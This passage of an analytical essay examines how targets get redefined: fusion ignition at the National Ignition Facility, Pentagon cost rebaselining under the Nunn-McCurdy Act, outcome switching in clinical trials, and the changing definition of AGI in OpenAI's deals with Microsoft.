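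The measure is much less useful to someone wondering when fusion will supply electricity. Popular Science's *National Ignition Facility Announces Record Amount Of Fusion Energy* handled this well by telling readers that getting more energy out than scientists put in was "still an elusive goal". A headline announcing that NIF had broken even would have badly misled readers about the facility, even though it was true of the fuel. In 2012, Quintenz had warned colleagues not to "overpromise or confuse", citing, among other examples, an article that implied another fusion project was close to breakeven.

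The next intermediate step was a burning plasma, in which alpha particles heat the fuel more than compression does. Ross, Ralph and colleagues (2021), in *Experiments conducted in the burning plasma regime with inertial fusion implosions*, reported reaching this state and producing more than 100 kJ of fusion energy. This was again a real change in the fuel's behavior, though target gain was still below 0.1.

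### Ignition by another criterion in 2021

On 8 August 2021, NIF produced 1.37 MJ of fusion energy, eight times its previous record, from 1.92 MJ of laser light, with a target gain of 0.72. The choice of definition for ignition now mattered because NIF was partway through the steep rise in fusion yield, where the 1997 committee had not expected experiments to stay for long.

The laboratory was careful at first, placing the result "at the threshold of fusion ignition", according to R&D World. Ma, a Livermore physicist, used similar words in testimony to Congress and defined ignition as getting more fusion energy than the laser delivered. Some outsiders were more generous. Stephen Bodner, who had criticised NIF since before its construction, told Physics Today for *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion* (2021) that the shot was close enough to ignition for him. The magazine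 updated the article's opening sentence the same day to clarify that the shot had not met the 1997 definition.

A year later the laboratory's scientists and their collaborators went further. Abu-Shawareb, Acree and Adams (2022), in *Lawson Criterion for Ignition Exceeded in an Inertial Fusion Experiment*, concluded that the August shot had ignited. They relied on the Lawson criterion, named after a physicist who studied the energy balance of fusion fuel in the 1950s. In simplified form, the balance for the hot centre of the fuel is:

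*rate of temperature rise × heat capacity = alpha heating − X-ray losses − heat conduction − work done in expanding*

While the capsule implodes, the last term adds heat because the surrounding material compresses the fuel. Once the fuel starts to expand, the term becomes a loss. The fuel ignites if alpha heating outweighs all the losses for long enough to cause a runaway rise in temperature. This condition does not directly include how much energy the laser used.

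Researchers cannot measure each term directly, so they have devised approximate tests. One test divides the energy of the alpha particles, which is a fifth of the fusion energy, by twice the heat energy in the centre of the fuel. The result must exceed 1.4. For the August shot, a fifth of 1,370 kJ is 274 kJ, and the centre held about 55 kJ, so the result is 274 ÷ 110, or about 2.5. A shot from the previous February produced 170 kJ of fusion energy with 17.4 kJ in the centre, which gives about 1.0. These results are far enough apart that small measurement errors would not change which shot passed.

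The August shot met nine such formulations. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues also listed the 1997 definition in their table of results, marking "No" because the shot did not meet it. They argued that this definition confuses ignition, which concerns the balance of heating and cooling, with gain, which compares total energies. They added that good methods for judging the heat balance had appeared only in the past decade.

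This is a good scientific argument, and the laboratory was fully open about the change. But the same table shows why a laboratory should not choose its criterion after seeing the result. The February shot had already passed one of the nine tests, with a likelihood of 100%, although it failed nearly all the others. Another test defines ignition as alpha heating that doubles the central temperature, which the 1997 committee had listed as a marker on the way to ignition. A less scrupulous laboratory could have picked a single test and announced ignition early, but passing all nine is much stronger evidence.

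NIF also could not yet ignite its fuel reliably, which was a practical reason for caution. Attempts to repeat the August shot produced only a third to a half as much energy.

### The 2022 shot and the record since

On 5 December 2022, NIF delivered 2.05 MJ of laser energy to a target and produced 3.15 MJ of fusion energy, as Laser Focus World's *National Ignition Facility achieves fusion ignition* (2022) reported. The target gain of 1.54 met the 1997 definition of ignition, which could be confirmed without settling the argument about the Lawson criterion.

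NIF has since repeated ignition several times. Its best result came on 7 April 2025, when it produced 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser energy, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). That record still stood in April 2026, as *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026) notes. The ratios for the main shots are:

| Announced or fired | Fusion energy | Fuel gain | Target gain | Facility gain |
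|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | 0.017 MJ | 1.9 | 0.009 | 0.00006 |
| August 2021 | 1.37 MJ | 76 | 0.72 | 0.005 |
| December 2022 | 3.15 MJ | About 160 | 1.54 | 0.01 |
| April 2025 | 8.6 MJ | About 430 | 4.13 | 0.03 |

The fuel gains for 2022 and 2025 are rough because they assume that the fuel received 20 kJ, which Abu-Shawareb and colleagues give as typical. The facility gains all assume 300 MJ of electricity. *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* (2025) lists a facility gain of 0.016 for NIF, which is consistent with using 300 MJ for a shot that yields about 5 MJ, such as the one in February 2024.

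Even the record shot produced fusion energy equal to only about 3% of the electricity used, and its target gain was below the gain of 6 that Livermore predicted in 1997. The laboratory has had to limit the laser to 1.9 MJ while it repairs damaged optics. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, described plans for a stronger laser that could produce more than 30 MJ of fusion energy from 2032. At today's electricity use, the facility gain would be about 0.1.

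Nobody had promised that NIF would produce net electricity, so it would be unfair to call this a failure to meet the target. The 1997 review said that a laser of this type was too inefficient for a power plant. The fault lies with descriptions that left out the word "laser". Laser Focus World wrote that the shot produced more energy "than used to drive it", and heise online's *National Ignition Facility reports new energy record in nuclear fusion* said that researchers had generated more energy than they put in. Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, was more precise at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), where she compared the fusion energy with the laser energy.

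### Whether the definition shifted

NIF's scientists used the word "ignition" in two senses, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has left some confusion about when it first happened. The 2022 paper on the August 2021 shot describes ignition as already achieved, and SciTechDaily ran the laboratory's account under the words "Ignition Confirmed" in *Nuclear Fusion Energy Breakthrough* (2022). But the laboratory's *Celebrating the Milestone of Ignition* dates the first ignition in any laboratory to December 2022. Both dates are defensible, but they depend on different definitions of ignition, which a casual reader may not know.

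NIF added new measures alongside the old one and did not replace it, so the charge that it moved the goalposts to claim success is mostly wrong. Laws and regulations fix some targets in weapons buying and clinical trials. No law fixed the 1997 definition, but it was public, came from outside the laboratory and could be checked by comparing just two energies. It made both the 2012 miss and the 2022 success obvious. Without it, the laboratory could have described the 2014 result as breakeven and the 2021 result as ignition, and outsiders would have needed to understand the physics to object.

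The definition also affected funding. In 2013 a National Academies committee called ignition an essential condition for starting a national programme to develop energy from laser fusion and similar approaches. The Department of Energy's *IFE Basic Research Needs Summary* later quoted that advice in making the case for such a programme, and cited the December 2022 shot as the one that achieved ignition. If the department had used the Lawson criterion instead, a shot sixteen months earlier would have met the condition, although the laboratory could not yet repeat it.

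## Weapons budgets and clinical trials: rules that keep the original target on record

NIF's 1997 definition of ignition lasted without a rule to protect it. But US weapons buyers and medical researchers changed their targets so often that Congress made rules to keep the original targets on record for weapons budgets, and medical journals and lawmakers did the same for clinical trials. Both sets of rules make a redefinition much easier to detect, but they have had less effect on what people do after detecting one.

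### The Nunn-McCurdy Act

In the early 1980s the costs of several American weapons, including the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile, rose far above plan. Congress responded in 1982 with the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which requires the Department of Defense to notify Congress if the unit cost of a major weapons programme grows by more than a set percentage.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, last updated in 2016, McCurdy expected bad publicity to force senior officials to ask whether a programme was still worth its new price. Senator John Tower, who at first opposed the idea, compared reports of cost growth to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

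Unit cost here means the department's total spending on developing a weapon, buying it and building facilities for it, divided by the number of units. A second version counts only the cost of buying. Since 1994 both have excluded inflation. The department compares the latest estimate with a baseline, a document that sets out the programme's planned cost, schedule and performance. It prepares the first full baseline before the programme enters engineering development. The department calls the decision to enter that phase Milestone B, so a "milestone" in this field is a decision point, not a target.

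The early law required a report to Congress when a programme's costs grew by 15%. At 25%, the Secretary of Defense also had to certify that the programme was essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do, that the new estimate was reasonable and that the managers could control further growth.

### Escaping the limits with a new baseline

Until 2006, the department measured cost growth only from the most recent baseline. It could approve a new baseline when a programme changed its requirements, entered a new phase or went too far over budget, and each new baseline reset the measured growth to zero.

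Congress's auditors looked into this practice, known as rebaselining, in GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005). Of the 81 programmes on which the department reported in 2003, 49 had changed their baseline more than once. The F/A-22 fighter had done so 14 times since 1992. The auditors compared the growth in procurement cost per unit that Congress saw with the growth since each programme's first baseline:

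| Programme | Change since latest baseline | Change since first baseline |
|---|---|---|
| F/A-22 fighter | −0.3% in 4 months | +72% in 143 months |
| Marine Corps H-1 helicopters | −1% in 20 months | +102% in 87 months |
| V-22 aircraft | +6% in 20 months | +132% in 212 months |
| Army medium trucks | −5% in 7 months | +155% in 177 months |
| Javelin anti-tank missile | +4% in 34 months | +208% in 174 months |

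A member of Congress who read the figures in the middle column would have thought all five programmes were under control. The department gave the longer history elsewhere in its reports, but only in figures that mixed real growth with inflation.

Managers needed new baselines because they cannot run a programme against a budget that everyone knows is impossible, and GAO agreed that a realistic baseline serves an important purpose. A senior official also had to approve each one. But the department used the same baseline both to manage the programme and to report on its performance, so Congress could learn very little from the reports about whether the programme had kept the promises that persuaded Congress to fund it.

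Congress could also be slow to learn of a change. The law did not require the department to announce a new baseline, whereas some AI developers must now by law publish changes to their safety frameworks. The department gave the Navy's DD(X) destroyer a new baseline in April 2002 but did not report it until April 2003, after Congress had passed that year's defence budget. The department also classified about half of its cost reports, usually because of one section on the weapon's performance. Congressional staff without security clearances therefore could not read the costs in those reports either.

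Programmes could also stay below the limits without rebaselining, because the department left out growth that it attributed to a smaller order or a more capable weapon when deciding whether they had breached them. The Comanche helicopter's baseline, for example, was $37.9 billion for 1,213 aircraft, or about $31 million each. By December 2002 the estimate was $32.9 billion for 650, or about $51 million each, a rise of 62%. After its adjustments the department reported a breach of 18%, which was below the limit for certification. Without such adjustments, 19 programmes would have passed the 25% limit between fiscal years 2001 and 2003, compared with the ten that the department reported.

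The adjustments have some justification, because a smaller order raises unit cost even if nobody has managed the programme badly. The department once cut its order for a small guided bomb from 24,000 to 12,600 because it expected to use fewer. The purchase price of each bomb fell slightly, from $24,000 to $23,000, but the fixed costs of development were spread over about half as many bombs. The official unit cost therefore rose by 17%, which was enough for a breach. A case like this is worth explaining to Congress, but the department made most of its adjustments before reporting, where Congress could not see them.

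### The test against the original baseline

In January 2006, through the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2006, Congress added a second test. The department must now compare each programme's unit cost with its original baseline as well as its current one. The U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions; applicability of reporting requirements; constant base year dollars* sets these limits:

| Type of breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
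|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% or more | 30% or more |
| Critical | 25% or more | 50% or more |

Suppose the department planned to pay 100 per unit, later raised the baseline to 140, and now expects to pay 160. That is 14% over the current baseline, just below the limit for a significant breach, so the old law would not have required the department to report it. But the new estimate is 60% over the original baseline, which makes it a critical breach.

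For the second test to make this difference, the cost has to rise in steps:

| New estimate | Current baseline | Growth over current | Growth over original (100) | Result since 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100 | 20% | 20% | Significant breach, new baseline of 120 |
| 140 | 120 | 17% | 40% | Significant breach, new baseline of 140 |
| 160 | 140 | 14% | 60% | Critical breach |

A single jump from 100 to 140 would be a critical breach because it is 40% over the current baseline. After a critical breach, the U.S. Code allows the department to treat the revised baseline as the original. The next estimate of 160 would then be only 14% over both the current and original baselines. So the law keeps the original baseline in place through gradual increases, but the department can replace it after a large enough overrun.

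Congress itself used this kind of reset when it introduced the test. If a programme was already more than 50% over its original baseline on 6 January 2006, its current baseline became its original one under the law. This spared the department many critical breaches on the first day. However, the cost reports on these programmes still had to show the first baseline, even though it could no longer trigger a breach.

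The amendment immediately made more cost overruns visible to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, 11 programmes that had not been in breach under the old rules now had significant breaches. The first cost report under the new rules listed 36 programmes over their original baselines. One was the Joint Strike Fighter, later the F-35, which was between 30% and 50% over, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline*.

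The limits leave out the cost of operating and maintaining a weapon, which can be two-thirds or more of its lifetime cost. They also apply to a whole programme, so high costs for individual units can be averaged out. By 2016 the estimated costs of the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had grown by 23% and 24% since the 2008 budget, but the programme as a whole had not breached the limits.

In 2009 Congress strengthened the law so that a programme with a critical breach is presumed to end unless the Secretary of Defense certifies that it should continue. The department must also find the root cause of the cost growth, withdraw the programme's last milestone approval and restructure the programme. In 2012 Congress made an exception to the withdrawal requirement for breaches caused mainly by a genuine change in the number of units needed.

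Even so, most programmes survive a critical breach. There were 24 such breaches between 2007 and 2015, and the Congressional Research Service names three programmes from those years that the department cancelled afterwards: a reconnaissance helicopter, a presidential helicopter and a set of vehicle radios. Breaches of both kinds fell from about six a year in 2007–2010 to about two a year in 2011–2015, but few analysts credited the Act. Tighter budgets, fewer new programmes and better cost estimates may all have contributed.

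### The Sentinel missile

The Sentinel is the US Air Force's planned replacement for the Minuteman III, its silo-based nuclear missile. When the programme passed Milestone B in September 2020, its expected cost was about $77.7 billion. The Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach on 18 January 2024, according to the Department of Defense, which announced the results of its review that July.

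The review estimated that a "reasonably modified" programme would cost $140.9 billion, 81% more than the 2020 estimate. Without modifications, the cost would have been close to $160 billion, according to Defense-Aerospace's *GAO report shows Minuteman III may remain in service until 2050*. Most of the growth came from the launch facilities and the work of converting them, not the missile. "There are reasons for the cost growth, but there are no excuses," said William LaPlante, the Department of Defense official in charge of buying weapons.

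LaPlante nevertheless certified that the Sentinel was essential to national security and had no alternative, so the programme continued. John Garamendi, a Democratic congressman and a leading critic of the missile, objected that the review had not covered whether the country needed its land-based missiles at their current levels. The Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* reports his objection and estimates that the cost would be $202 billion, including future inflation.

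Garamendi has a point about the procedure, because the law asks the Secretary of Defense to judge whether a weapon is essential when the Secretary's own department wants it. But an overrun does not prove that the department was wrong. The money already spent is gone even if the program is cancelled, and a missile that was worth much more than $78 billion to the country may still be worth $141 billion. The Act requires officials to make this argument in public, but those who consider the weapon indispensable will seldom stop because of its price.

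The breach did change the programme in other ways. The department withdrew the Milestone B approval and its baselines (GAO, *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities*, 2026). In spring 2025 the Air Force dropped its plan to reuse the old silos, which had proved too decayed or too expensive to upgrade. It now intends to build 450 new ones. Up to 120 of these could be on land it doesn't yet own (Hadley, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, 2026).

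The schedule has also slipped. The Air Force first expected the missile to enter service in 2029 and now expects the early 2030s (Losey, 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*). In February 2026 GAO put the first flight in March 2028, about four years late (Military Times, 2026). By September the programme had stacked an inert missile upright and was on track for flight tests in 2027, earlier than GAO had estimated (Stassis, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*).

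Almost three years after the breach, the public still has no new official cost estimate. In April 2026, a Pentagon official told the Senate that the estimate would be complete in the summer (Salem, 2026, *Sentinel cost estimate to be provided this summer*). The figures were still not ready when Aviation Week published *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026) reported that the new approval was close but had not yet come as of 5 December 2026.

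With that approval, the Sentinel will get a new baseline, which the department may treat as the original because the breach was critical. If the new baseline were $140.9 billion for the same number of missiles, the next critical breach would come at about $176 billion. That is more than twice the 2020 estimate, but the official growth would be 25%. Anyone comparing the programme with what Congress first agreed to will have to look up the old figure.

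### Outcome switching in clinical trials

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, usually by comparing patients who receive it with patients who don't. Researchers choose a primary outcome in advance, such as the number of heart attacks within a year, and design the trial around it. They also choose secondary outcomes, such as blood pressure or days in hospital. Outcome switching means changing these outcomes when reporting the results, for example by leaving out a planned outcome, adding a new one or promoting a secondary outcome to primary.

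This can make a useless drug look effective. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when the treatment has no effect. Suppose a team measures 20 independent outcomes for a drug that does nothing. The chance of at least one significant result is

*1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64*

If the team reports that result as if it had been the original target, readers will think the risk of a false alarm was 5% when it was 64%. Outcomes in a real trial tend to be related, so the risk is usually lower than 64%, but it is still well above 5%.

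Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers, is a well-documented example. *Clinical trials and drug promotion* (Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield, 2008) compares the trial's protocol, its written plan, with the 2001 paper reporting its results. The protocol listed two primary and six secondary outcomes, and the drug did not beat the placebo on any of them. The trial's researchers tested at least 19 more outcomes and found a benefit on four. The 2001 paper presented paroxetine to doctors as effective for major depression in adolescents.

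Study 329 was unusual mainly because so much of the evidence became public. For *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan and colleagues (2004) obtained the protocols of 102 trials from Danish ethics committees. In 62% of the trials, the published papers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. When Chan's team asked the trial researchers whether they had left any outcomes unreported, 86% of those who answered said no, although the documents showed otherwise.

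Readers at the time could rarely make this comparison because protocols were usually private. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a trial only if its researchers had entered it in a public registry. From July 2005, new trials had to be registered before the first patient enrolled. A 2007 US law required registration for many trials of drugs and medical devices. Researchers can update an entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, but the site keeps the earlier versions with their dates, so anyone can look up the outcome first registered, much as Congress can look up an original baseline.

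The rules allow changes. A team may discover that its planned measure is unreliable or that a better one has become available. Under CONSORT, a widely used guideline for reporting trials, authors should state any change to the outcomes after the trial began and give the reason, which makes the change an open revision.

Registration alone did not stop researchers from switching outcomes. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) examined 323 trials in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*. Only 147 were properly registered, meaning before the trial ended and with a clear primary outcome. Of these, 31% reported a different primary outcome when published. Mathieu's team could judge the effect of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 it favoured a significant result. The sample is small, but honest corrections should not favour significant results so often.

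### The COMPare study

In late 2015, a University of Oxford team led by Ben Goldacre, a doctor and researcher, tested whether journals would correct outcome switching if someone pointed it out. The project, COMPare, examined all 67 trials published over six weeks in five leading journals that endorsed CONSORT: the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*.

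For each trial, the team looked for a protocol dated before the trial began. Only 29 of the trials had a public one, so for the rest the team used the registry entry from before the start. The team then checked whether the paper reported every planned outcome and identified any new outcomes as new. It did not penalize changes that were declared in the paper.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) published the results in *COMPare*:

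| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Trials that reported all outcomes correctly | 9 of 67 |
| Planned outcomes missing from the papers | 354 |
| New outcomes added without saying so | 357 |
| Primary outcomes reported correctly, on average | 76% |
| Secondary outcomes reported correctly, on average | 55% |
| Correction letters published | 23 of 58 |

The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials with discrepancies. *Annals* and the *BMJ* published all the letters they received, *The Lancet* published most, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Published letters typically took about three months to appear, by which time many doctors would already have read the original paper.

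These journals had helped create the registration rule, and each had promised to follow a guideline on declaring changes. Two of the five still refused to print any of the outside team's letters, even though the original targets were on record and the team had done the comparison for free.

### Objections to COMPare's method

The editors of *Annals* published the letters but disputed the method. In *Discrepancies Between Prespecified and Reported Outcomes* (2016), they argued that COMPare relied too heavily on the earliest registry entries, which are often vague, out of date or wrong. COMPare ignored later amendments and unpublished protocols, some of which the editors had seen during peer review. They warned readers not to treat COMPare's assessments as an accurate measure of a paper's quality.

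Many of the trials' researchers objected too. Some said the proper standard was the final analysis plan, as long as they had completed it before anyone knew which patients had received which treatment. Others said they had saved some outcomes for a later paper because journals limit the length of papers.

The argument about the final plan is a good defence against the charge of bias, because a researcher who cannot see which group is doing better cannot choose the outcome that favours the drug. But it does not explain why the paper does not mention the change. Under CONSORT, researchers should report all changes made after the trial begins, and a sentence would usually be enough. Readers also can't check an amendment that only the editors have seen. Responsibility for vague registry entries lies with the researchers who wrote them and the journals that accepted them.

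The objections limit what the 87% figure means. COMPare wrote a letter if a paper had even one undeclared discrepancy, so a trial that left out a minor secondary outcome counted among the 58 along with one that had replaced its primary outcome. The figure therefore doesn't show that 87% of the trials misled readers about whether the treatment worked. The 76% figure for primary outcomes is a better guide to the serious cases, but even that includes some careless omissions, because COMPare checked only whether researchers had declared their changes and not why they had made them.

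### Later measurements, and who makes the decision

A larger review has since shown how uncertain the overall rate is. In *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*, the TARG Meta-Research Group and Collaborators (2023) combined the results of 89 articles, most of them about clinical trials. They estimated that anywhere from 10% to 68% of studies in a new sample would have a discrepancy in a primary outcome, and 13% to 95% in a secondary outcome. The ranges are wide partly because medical fields differ and partly because reviewers disagree about what counts as a discrepancy. COMPare's figures fall within these ranges, as would much lower or higher ones.

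One obvious remedy is to show peer reviewers the registered outcome. *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials* (Jones et al., 2022) tested this at 13 medical journals. At first the journals reviewed papers as usual. Later, they gave reviewers a sheet with the date of registration, the date the trial began to enrol patients and the primary outcome registered when enrolment began. Among the published papers, 38% from the first period and 40% from the second had a clear primary outcome that matched one registered in advance. The statistical analysis showed no sign of an improvement.

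The experiment covered only 173 published trials, so it could have missed a modest effect. Reviewers also couldn't fix a registration that was late or vague. Still, showing them the original outcome made little visible difference. They were not obliged to act on it, and an editor could accept the paper anyway.

There is some evidence that registration changes results in a more basic way. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large, US government-funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their primary outcomes in advance. This drop is what one would expect if researchers could no longer choose their outcome afterwards, though other things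 also changed over those decades, and new treatments may have had more trouble improving on care that was already good.

It also matters whether whoever judges the results has to use the original target. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug, receives the protocol before a trial and judges the results against it. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's verdicts on 74 antidepressant trials with what appeared in journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and researchers published 37 of these. Of the other 36, researchers left 22 unpublished, published 11 in a way that made the drug look effective, and published only three as failures. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA judged 51% of all 74 to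 be positive.

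## The definition of artificial general intelligence in OpenAI's charter and Microsoft contract

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its largest outside investor, made their partnership depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most of the work people do. At first, they had no independent judge like the FDA. OpenAI wrote the definition and its board could decide when the company had met it, while Microsoft stood to lose if the board decided it had. The two companies later changed the definition, then changed who would decide, and in 2026 stopped linking their payments to AGI.

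### The charter's definition and pledge

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter does not specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether a system outperforms people if it does better work at ten times the cost. Suppose desk work accounts for 60% of a country's wages but 45% of its working hours. A system that beats people at all desk work and no manual work would be AGI if "most" is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours.

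Even careful paraphrases of OpenAI's definition change what counts as artificial general intelligence. Fortune (2025) describes the definition as covering "cognitive tasks" that a system does at least as well as a human. That version leaves out manual work and requires only that a system match people, so a system could meet it years before it met the charter's definition.

In the charter, OpenAI also promises that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

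This is an early if-then commitment. Its trigger is a rival's progress, whereas the trigger in OpenAI's later Preparedness Framework is a dangerous capability of its own models. Because the charter's trigger depends on a forecast, the duty could begin before anyone had built AGI. The charter doesn't name anyone to make the forecast.

### What the Microsoft contract tied to AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. It also gave a new description of AGI as a system that masters a field to the level of a world expert and masters more fields than any one person. The contract kept the charter's definition almost word for word, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The public could read the 36-page contract only after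 it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

OpenAI had stated on its website that its board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that such a system was "excluded from IP licenses" and other commercial terms with Microsoft, according to CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. Accounts differ on whether Microsoft would have lost access only to the new system or to all of OpenAI's technology. Jin (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* that the contract also barred Microsoft from developing AGI on its own.

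The exclusion served a public purpose because it would have let OpenAI's board, which ran a nonprofit with a charter that put its main duty to humanity, keep the most powerful systems from an investor. But the board also oversaw a business that would gain from cutting Microsoft off, which the technology writer Siegler calls "a huge conflict of interest". He writes that the board had to consult Microsoft before deciding, whereas Fortune reports that OpenAI could decide alone.

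According to Jin, some Microsoft executives objected to the clause in 2019 because they thought it arbitrary and unenforceable. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, accepted it because his company was so far behind in AI.

Each set of terms gave the parties different reasons to want an early or a late finding:

| Terms | What counts as AGI | Who decides | Who gains from an early finding | Who gains from a late one |
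|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter pledge, 2018 | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Nobody named | The rival project, which gets OpenAI's help | OpenAI, which can keep competing |
| Contract, 2019 | The same | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, which can withhold AGI from Microsoft | Microsoft, which keeps its access |
| Agreement of 2023, as reported | The ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, but the test is harder to pass early | Microsoft |
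| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | OpenAI, which stops sharing revenue | Microsoft, which keeps receiving it |
| April 2026 | Not mentioned | Nobody named | Neither, as far as payments go | Neither, as far as payments go |

The charter pledge depends on a finding that a rival is close to AGI, while the other terms depend on a finding that OpenAI has built AGI.

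### The $100 billion definition

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies' 2023 agreement contained a very different test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage. Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. This sum was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave to investors.

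The number came from the limits on investors' earnings in the business OpenAI set up in 2019. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote at the time that Microsoft's limit was "larger than 90% of public companies", according to GeekWire. Under the 2023 test, OpenAI could not cut Microsoft off on the grounds that it had achieved AGI until its technology could earn investors everything they were due.

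An investor could reasonably want a profit threshold, but it is a poor measure of what a system can do. A company could make $100 billion from a modest chatbot with enough subscribers and advertisers. The test also concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI's board could have declared AGI based on a sales forecast, which Microsoft could have disputed.

If the report is accurate, the companies redefined artificial general intelligence in an agreement they had not disclosed, while OpenAI's public charter kept the old definition. Anyone who relied on the charter to work out when Microsoft would lose its rights would have used the wrong test.

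### The expert panel

By 2025 each company needed something from the other. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated mission alongside its owners' interests. Microsoft could veto the change under rights it had held since 2019, GeekWire reports. Microsoft worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early, according to Fortune. Jin reported that Microsoft wanted to remove the clause or keep exclusive access to the technology after AGI.

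Microsoft got much of what it wanted in the agreement of 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 and cover systems built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft could now also pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

Several contract terms still depended on the panel's finding. Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the right to offer developers access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, lasted until AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts the share at roughly 20%.

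If OpenAI took in $50 billion a year, a year's delay in verification would be worth about $10 billion to Microsoft. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would bear about $2.7 billion of the $10 billion cost through its shares, leaving it about $7.3 billion better off before tax. OpenAI's other shareholders would bear the rest. Microsoft did have one reason to want an earlier declaration. Until AGI was declared, the agreement limited the computing power Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology.

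Having an outside panel verify OpenAI's claim to have built AGI was an improvement on letting its own board decide. But the companies did not say who would sit on the panel, who would choose them or which definition they would apply. The panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. It could stop a premature claim, which would protect Microsoft, but the published terms gave it no way to raise the matter if OpenAI built AGI and did not declare it.

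### The 2026 amendment

When OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon on 27 February 2026, it issued a joint statement with Microsoft saying that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" (OpenAI, 2026). The two companies still did not publish the definition, so readers could not tell whether it was the charter's, the $100 billion test or something else.

Two months later the companies amended the agreement again, and those terms are the latest they have published. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", but only up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

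The announcement never mentions AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was dead, and *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026) reached the same conclusion. That is plainly right for payments. But the announcement also doesn't mention the panel or Microsoft's access to research methods, so an AGI finding could conceivably still end that access before 2030.

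Both companies accepted the change. OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider and has a cap on what it must pay Microsoft, while Microsoft no longer risks losing those payments if AGI is declared. But OpenAI had told the public that the AGI exclusion would help protect its mission, and it did not say plainly that the exclusion was gone. Most of that protection had already disappeared in October 2025, when Microsoft gained rights to models built after AGI.

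### How company leaders use the word

*OpenAI has an AGI problem* quotes Altman's January 2025 statement that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". By August he was calling AGI "not a super useful term". Nadella had already dismissed the idea of a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself. The Decoder found this skepticism hard to reconcile with the October agreement, in which OpenAI and Microsoft made large sums depend on that milestone.

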